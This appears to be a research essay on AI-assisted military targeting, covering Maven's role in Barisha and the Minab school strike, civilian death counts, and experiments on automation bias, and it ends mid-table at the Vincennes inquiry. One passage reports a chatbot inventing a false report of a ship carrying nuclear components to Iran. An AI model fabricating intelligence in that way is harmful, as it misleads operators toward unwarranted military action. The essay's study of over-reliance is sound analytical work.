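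A similar comparison today would lack official casualty figures. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the military's Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command's latest announcement gave the locations of two strikes and little else. By 3 December 2026, it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, a faster pace than Airwars recorded in the two years after Maven arrived.

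### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, home from work at an olive press.

Most of the American surveillance was trained on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the van, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but has never released the results.

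Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and a tester scoring the footage would count that as a rather impressive success. The attack went wrong at the next step, when somebody had to decide who was in the van and whether they threatened the raiding party. A detection does not answer either question, but nobody was considering whether to shoot at the van until Maven marked it.

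For this reason Barisha is better evidence than the Somalia totals that AI contributed to civilian deaths, even though it is only one incident. If the account in Manson's book is right, the men would probably have driven past unnoticed without the software. That doesn't make Maven the main cause, since a person chose to attack. The military could reply that if the van had carried ISIS fighters coming to defend al-Baghdadi, the same detection might have saved American lives. Judging the tool fairly would require knowing how often its extra detections were fighters and how often they were civilians. The public knows the details of only one such case, and learned of Maven's part in it seven years later.

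### Strikes with no record of the software

On 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria, retaliating for a drone attack that had killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (The National, 2024) reported that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, had told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms helped narrow down the targets. Moore also said that people checked every recommendation and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

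One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was a few metres away. Late in 2024 the military accepted that the night's strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and in July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. An Air Force general had by then sent the family a condolence letter that did not explain what had happened.

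This looked like the first time any military had admitted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. But Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about the software, a Central Command spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

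The two answers conflict, because if the command cannot tell which strikes used AI, its investigators had no good basis for deciding that this one didn't. Central Command also put the night's total at more than 85 targets, the same number Moore gave for strikes that algorithms had supported. Unless Moore was exaggerating, algorithms supported nearly every strike that night.

Officials may have exaggerated their use of AI. In early 2024, using AI made a headquarters look good, but the association became awkward once a named student had died. The lack of records let officials claim to have used it in one year and back away from the claim in another.

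Civilian harm assessments would not have filled the gap. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of them and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose the target. Recording the use of AI would not be hard, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image recognition, already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. If strike logs carried the same disclosure, the military could compare how often strikes with and without AI assistance killed civilians. At present, even the Pentagon apparently cannot work out the rate. Jessica Dorsey told The Independent (*‘We want to use it for everything’*, 2026) that a state is responsible for knowing whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

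### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck by American forces on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. Airwars calculated that the two countries declared more targets hit in the first 100 hours than the coalition against ISIS had in its first six months. The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his staff were using advanced AI to process large amounts of data and said that humans made the final decisions.

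Accounts differ on what the AI did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the language model scans and summarises documents, while Maven can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Albergotti adds that the AI is mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites come from a list American analysts have compiled over decades.

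Both accounts could be true if the software drew most of its suggestions from the old list. That would fit what officials later told Bloomberg about the Minab school. They said staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven apparently helped the military decide which entries on a long list to hit first, and didn't discover the site itself.

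### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the Iranian armed forces. The school building had once been part of the base. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation of the strike. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* adds that the watchtowers near the building had gone. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

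An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019. The Decoder reports that the analyst used a digital tool not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strikes. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. Analysts reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody updated the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the target to Central Command with coding that still marked the school as military.

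The site's label was out of date, but the imagery behind the strike may well have shown a school to anyone who examined it with that possibility in mind. The imagery was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, by which time the playground markings were already there. The usual shorthand, "outdated data", is therefore a little too simple.

Planners had at least three more chances to catch the error. Intelligence agencies could have vetted the target, which the Joint Chiefs' doctrine describes as an optional check. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. Staff would also normally have reviewed the targets again in the last day or two before the attack. Albergotti points out that they had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared recent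 images with older ones.

The most troubling missed chance came when, as Cohen reported, senior commanders bypassed database alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes the alerts as repeated and built into the platform where staff develop targets.

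### The strike and the death toll

At least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy on the morning of 28 February, while children were in class. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. On 7 March, Trump told reporters that Iran had done it, "because they're very inaccurate, as you know, with their munitions". The next day, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. ProPublica notes that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

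Trump's argument assumed that a force with accurate weapons would not hit a school. The weapon's accuracy was not the problem at Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building itself and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had strayed, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest comes from Minab's prosecutor, whose breakdown of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to only 155 (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. In the first two weeks, the press gave higher minimums, 165 in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and 175 in The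 Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

Iranian state media gave the highest figure, but news organisations disagree about what it was. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Naharnet, gives 168 people in all, most of them children. Cohen gives 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. Since 168 appears in both, one is probably a misreading of the other. The UN and Airwars figures are the best available because both bodies had months to compare sources. They may have used some of the same sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

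### Who or what was to blame

Officials initially blamed "human error in wartime", telling The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, agreed, blaming the many people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

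Bloomberg's investigation, published on 18 September, relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. They described three failures: bad intelligence, old satellite images, and too much reliance on Maven by some Central Command staff. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, though it is not clear why.

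This is automation bias in the form of an error of omission. The staff apparently took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean the record was sound, but the software was not checking the record. The usual worry about AI targeting is that an officer will believe a machine's false output, but no one has reported that Maven produced false output about Minab.

Albergotti's point about the internet search is correct but incomplete. Software that compared each target with public maps would probably have identified the school. But the software in use did not make that comparison, and a planner who assumed it did had less reason to check by hand. The failure therefore involved both too little automation and too much trust in it. Albergotti wrote in March, six months before the officials involved in the review described their findings, that the speculation about AI had turned out to be wrong.

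A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts confirmed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the information it puts into Maven. This division of responsibility is reasonable on paper, but it only works if users know about it, and some evidently did not. A company that sells a platform for speeding up targeting has some reason to find out what its customers think the platform does. Palantir was well placed to ask, because it employs several former senior officers, some of whom hold clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

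After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence on a target, look for reasons to rule it out and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

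The new features are probably an improvement, but "some anomalies" doesn't tell a commander how many bad records passed through unflagged. Without that number, a commander can't tell whether the check finds nine in ten bad records or one in ten. In February staff relied on a check that did not exist, and they may now repeat the mistake by relying on one whose miss rate nobody has published.

CNN's account puts more of the blame on commanders and is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the staff using Maven could see the alerts about old data, they had the warnings they were expecting, and someone overrode them. If the alerts stayed in the underlying databases and never appeared on Maven's screens, the staff may have assumed there were no problems with the data. Both could have happened to different people in the same headquarters. The public accounts do not settle what happened, and this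 matters because a better display would fix the second problem but would not stop a commander from ignoring warnings.

The answer also matters legally. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", because the attackers knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. A commander who dismissed an alert about old data would come close to that description, closer than an analyst who did not know about the risk because they wrongly believed the software had checked for old data. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report.

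### How much the pace explains

Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmations. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and the military hit over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Teams that specialise in preventing civilian harm had shrunk to almost nothing, and none of their members reviewed Minab before the launch.

Still, the pace is a weaker excuse than it appears. Checking each of 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours, which 63 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. Analysts may have only minutes to identify a mobile missile launcher, but the Minab compound was a fixed site that had been on file for years, so they could have checked it before the day of the attack. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its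 intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said it was already hard to find people for it in 2017, which suggests a shortage of trained analysts that faster software would not fix.

The pace did affect how much damage wrong labels on old entries could do. If 1% of the old entries were mislabeled (an invented figure), a campaign that hit 50 fixed targets a day would strike one wrong site every two days, and intelligence officers might notice the pattern within about a week. At 1,000 targets a day, it would strike ten wrong sites before anyone had assessed the first. Investigators finished the early damage assessments of Minab about a week after the strike, by which time the US military had attacked thousands more targets.

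AI also caused a different kind of error during the same period. Torpey recounts that a special operations analyst used a chatbot, which produced a false report that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and that the US military nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot had invented the information, so checking its sources would have exposed the error, whereas a planner at Minab who checked Maven's source would have found an official database with the same information.

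### The inquiry

The first two phases of the military's damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. The Pentagon then appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate. Commanders still had not ordered the third phase of the assessment by early July.

The general submitted a report to Central Command in April, and Central Command kept it. The official explanation was that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. One of Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the findings and that only a handful of officers could see them. Commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used that information to avoid another Minab. Keeping the inquiry from the public doesn't explain the secrecy within the military, because targeting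 cells could have been warned about their own database without publishing anything.

In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played. The Pentagon cited the investigation and gave no public answer. In May, Admiral Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, the closest the military has come to accepting responsibility. In the summer, about two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account. Trump said of the inquiry, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report", but officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

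The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus is very likely right, and nobody with knowledge of the strike has suggested otherwise. It is still unclear whether that person had seen a current photograph, an alert about the age of the file, or only a name near the top of Maven's list before approving the strike.

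## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Central Command staff apparently assumed the record on the Minab school was sound because Maven had not flagged a problem with it. In the 1990s, psychologists produced the same mistake in laboratory experiments with students using a joystick in a simulated cockpit. Researchers have since measured how often the general public, radiologists, officer cadets and soldiers follow a machine that is wrong, and how often they ignore one that is right. The rates range from a few per cent to about two thirds. They vary partly with how the researchers counted, and partly with what people had heard about the machine and how easily they could check it.

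### The cockpit experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid to students who flew it without one. Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, *Automation*, gives the method and results in more detail.

Each of 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. There were 100 of these events over eight trials, which together took a little over an hour. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It was right for 88 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make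 mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

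In Aviation Today (2000), a columnist wrote that the results should set off alarm bells about modern cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall, so a designer who removed it would have made the average flight worse. The gain and the loss can be put on one scale. Each event the aid got right brought about 0.13 extra correct responses, and each event it got wrong cost about 0.52. If *w* is the share of events it gets wrong, the aid breaks even when

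0.13 × (1 − *w*) = 0.52 × *w*

which gives a *w* of about 20%. An aid that was right 70% of the time would have lowered the average score by between six and seven points, whatever accuracy its maker claimed. The sum assumes that students would go on relying on a worse aid just as much, and that every event matters equally. In targeting, a wrong strike usually matters far more than a missed one, so an aid would have to be right more often than this to be worth having.

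On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. This complicates the idea that an accurate figure would prevent over-reliance, because the students followed bad instructions even though their estimate was too low. Students who thought the aid erred more often tended to make fewer mistakes themselves. (Skitka interprets this correlation the other way round in her discussion, apparently because she treats the estimated number of failures as a measure of reliability.) Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges tended to make the most mistakes.

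### Aids that are nearly always right

A very reliable aid can make its users worse at catching the errors it still makes. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the experiments on automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, the review found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Psychologists who study visual search find something similar without any machine advice: people looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that users are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift. The last two conditions would be familiar in a wartime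 headquarters.

Checking a system less is a sensible response to its good record, which makes the habit hard to train away. Armies may still be better off with a more accurate system, because fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems each nominate 1,000 targets. The first is correct 90% of the time, and its wary reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors, so 40 get through. The second is correct 99% of the time, and its relaxed reviewers catch only two of the ten errors, so eight get through.

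If the better system's accuracy falls to 90% in a new city and reviewers still catch only one error in five, 80 errors get through, twice as many as with the system that nobody trusted. The earlier figure of 99% was accurate when it was measured, but the extra errors get through because reviewers who relied on it stopped checking carefully.

An experiment with mammograms shows how quickly people can come to trust machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most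 experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

Ten good suggestions were enough to lead these specialists to follow bad ones in their own job. The drop somewhat overstates the harm, because it compares wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. A radiologist who would have rated 65% of cases correctly alone loses 45 points to bad suggestions, not 60. Studies often lack this comparison, and Lyell and Coiera complain that few tested their error rates against a control group.

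Lyell and Coiera also challenge the older view that automation bias comes from juggling several tasks, as the students in the cockpit had to. They found it in single tasks too, mostly diagnoses that were hard to check. Choosing a target is closer to a diagnosis than to watching gauges, since a planner checking a label may need time to compare old and new photographs. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load on users, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescription errors, found that neither complex tasks nor interruptions changed the rate of automation bias.

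### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Most of these experiments used students or medical staff. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, instead gave a military task to members of the general public. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Sweden.

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The survey described half of the advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes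 under these conditions" and the other half as "still undergoing testing". The advice was right or wrong at random, so advisers were right about half of the time regardless of their description.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of rounds with advice. A tested human analyst persuaded them most often, but among advisers still in testing, the algorithm persuaded them more often than the human did. Perhaps people expect an unfinished machine to be more useful than a half-trained person.

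Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant from 0 to 1 on familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score changed their answer on an algorithm's advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the highest score. They attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

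The rising part of the curve is better supported than the fall. The model's coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, and three quarters of participants scored below 0.32. The figure of 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the same equation gives about 19%, roughly the rate for people who knew nothing about AI. The raw averages do fall, however, and they peak earlier than the model's curve. For most people in the survey, a little more background in AI went with a little more willingness to follow the algorithm. A short introduction to AI might have the same effect on an army's analysts.

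The count of changed answers also doesn't measure automation bias alone, because it includes answers changed after correct advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where coin tosses would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice, so many of these changes were reasonable.

### Cadets and the claim of testing

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had been to university. To compare avoidable mistakes, they looked at the easier rounds, in which every identifying feature was at least partly visible and participants could check the advice against the picture.

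| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because about half of the rounds counted had correct advice. The last row of the table counts only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets were misled less than half as often as the public.

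The third row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets discarded good advice as often as civilians did. But they coded right advice as rejected whenever the participant didn't switch to it, and the total of 516 rounds is about the number in which cadets got any advice from an algorithm on an easier picture. The 229 recorded rejections therefore seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the algorithm agreed. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the test, they already had the right answer in about 200 of the roughly 258 rounds with right advice. Only about 30 of the 229 would then be real rejections, out of some 60 occasions when right advice could have helped. The same rough calculation for the public gives about 300 rejections out of 380. Practice had no time limit, so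 these estimates could be well off, but the 44% and 45% are not good evidence that people reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They may have learned judgement at West Point, or the academy may admit people who already had it. They were much better at the task than the public, who scored 52% in practice, but adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, and the public had answered in 2022, before most of them could have used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the samples are still comparable, but acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible.

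Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. This is the most important result for anyone worried about overstated claims. (The summary tables give overall rates of change about twice as high as those in the text, so the ratio is safer to rely on than the percentages.) Among comparable members of the public, the information about testing made almost no difference, with rates of 11.7% and 11.4%.

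Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement. In one sense it is, since people should trust a tested adviser more than an untested one. But the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other. Its advice was right at random, so the description gave cadets no true information about the advice in front of them. Members of the public ignored this false description, but it influenced the cadets because they paid attention to evidence of quality, as officers should.

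The effect was small, and in most rounds cadets kept their own answer. But the sentence gave no score, error rate or tester's name, and an official figure of 90%, approved by a general, would presumably have a larger effect. The study doesn't report how many of the extra changes followed correct advice.

### What officers say they would trust

Senior officers respond to claims of precision in a similar way, at least in surveys. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The American military chooses its generals and admirals from this group, most of whom were between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including purpose, precision, autonomy, expected civilian deaths and regulation,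 so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each on trust separately.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for a technology with "moderate" precision, 0.62 for "substantial" and 0.70 for "maximum". Full autonomy reduced trust to 0.59, from 0.68 for a system that shared control with a person. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Officers' trust was 0.31 lower for technologies that killed the most civilians than for those that killed almost none.

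That is reassuring about the officers' values. But a commander deciding whether to adopt a system has only an estimate of how many civilians it will kill, often from the same people who supply the precision figure. The military's own counts of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria were far too low. The survey measures how officers would respond to true information, and an overstated claim would presumably affect them the same way.

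The word "precision" was ambiguous here too. Lushenko takes greater precision to imply fewer false positives, and one officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems without a human to hold accountable. Another officer could have read the word as describing where the bomb lands, and both would have chosen a higher option.

Officers also trusted a technology about 0.09 more if it was subject to international regulation than if it was not. Saying that a system is overseen may therefore affect trust in the same way as saying that it has been tested. The added trust is reasonable if the overseers can find errors, but otherwise trust rises without mistakes becoming less common.

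### Experiments in which soldiers distrusted the machine

The largest military study found no automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

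This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers rubber-stamp whatever a computer recommends, and Shereshevsky is right that legal scholars have often assumed this without testing it. But the experiment compared a human adviser with a machine, and someone can prefer the human and still approve far too many strikes recommended by both. To measure the kind of over-reliance that matters for targeting, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew were wrong and count how often participants approved them. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

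More detail made participants more willing to accept the software's recommendations, and the researchers say it also made their evaluations more thoughtful. Even if so, whether it made them right more often depends on the quality of the detail. At Minab, for example, a planner given an explanation drawn from the target database would have read that the building belonged to a naval base. Participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes, according to a reader's notes on the paper under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), and no screen design would remove that influence.

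In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The cadets played a gunner operating a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of image recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often cadets made the correct decision.

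The cadets knew that the labels might be wrong and could see the stranger for themselves, so they may not have needed advice. But they badly needed it in the films where he carried a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, cadets made the right decision only about 29% of the time in those films, compared with about 93% when he carried a rifle. That would mean they usually shot the man with the camera, and a correct label didn't stop them. With 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the labels. But relying too little on software also harms people, and an army should want its gunners to hear a software warning that there is no weapon.

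### Whether warnings and second reviewers help

Armed forces usually answer worries about automation bias by promising training and a second reviewer. Skitka tested both in a follow-up to the cockpit experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told they must verify all of the aid's output, and some learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

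A second crew member, the word on the screen and the order to verify made no difference to either kind of error. Only teaching students about the bias helped. Those students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to do, which may have weakened the check, but a second reviewer in a targeting cell would probably have other work too. Skitka adds that a parallel study at NASA also found the bias in pairs of pilots.

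A later paper, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, concludes that the remedies researchers had tried by then, including those that focus on verification, had had little success. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" is part of the problem because it suggests a single fault in the user. They say several mechanisms can lead to the same error, and training or new procedures do not address them all.

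Kahn and colleagues, reviewing the research on design, are more hopeful about systems that get users to verify results independently. This need not conflict with Skitka's findings, because telling people to verify is different from building the check into the task. The aircraft surveys built it in, perhaps unintentionally, by having participants commit to their own answer before they saw any advice. The cadets then followed wrong advice 8% of the time and the public 18%, while the students in the cockpit, who had no such step, followed 65% of their aid's wrong instructions. The experiments differ in so many other ways that the order of judgement and advice can't explain the whole difference. An army could easily test the effect of order by asking half of its analysts to write down what a building is before the software's label appears, then comparing their errors with those of the other half.

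### Minutes in a survey and months in a headquarters

All of these experiments differ greatly from work in a targeting cell, but the differences do not all bias the results in the same direction. Low stakes probably make people too willing to accept advice. The West Point cadets stood to gain 0.1% of their course marks for taking part, and nobody died if they misidentified an aircraft. The Israeli participants became more suspicious of the software as the imagined collateral damage grew, so real deaths might make officers even more cautious.

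Pressure from above probably makes soldiers more likely to follow a machine's advice. No participant in the Israeli experiment had a commander who wanted more targets by the evening, or a colleague who had approved twice as many. The officer B., who told +972 about Lavender, spent about 20 seconds on each name after the army had approved sweeping use of its lists. That could be obedience more than bias. Kahn and colleagues accept that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers and an experiment on individuals won't detect it. They suggest testing this with teams. Until someone does, the experiment and the accounts from Gaza can both be right, because soldiers may distrust a machine when researchers ask for their opinion but follow it when their unit expects them to.

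Seven or ten seconds per picture is less unrealistic than it sounds, given the accounts of rushed reviews. The experiment's short duration is a bigger limitation. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, with no chance to get used to the adviser. Real users may work with the same software for months, and research on reliable aids suggests that they would become less vigilant over that time if the software performed well. Patriot crews came to trust their automated system through years of practice and training, which no survey reproduces.

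The military experiments also used simple labels and recommendations, whereas Maven now includes a language model that writes summaries. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. Fluent prose is plausibly more persuasive than a box around a vehicle, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

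The most serious gap is that none of these experiments measured how often officers overlook something when software gives no warning, which is the kind of error staff made at Minab. The surveys by Horowitz and Kahn and by Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission, because participants could not revise an answer unless the adviser had given them one. The Israeli and Australian experiments did not measure errors of omission either. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce, and the training that reduced their other errors did not reduce these.

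## Inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Accident inquiries cover much of what the experiments left out. The crews had trained on one system for months or years, believed they were under attack, and fired real missiles. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed a near-perfect success rate for the Patriot, then lowered it over the next year.

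### What the Vincennes recorded

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was flying a regular route to Dubai and had left 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

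The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and displays. The computers recorded the radar's measurements, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the recordings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his report and the comments of the commanders who reviewed it.

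| | On the tapes | In the crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Mode III only | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
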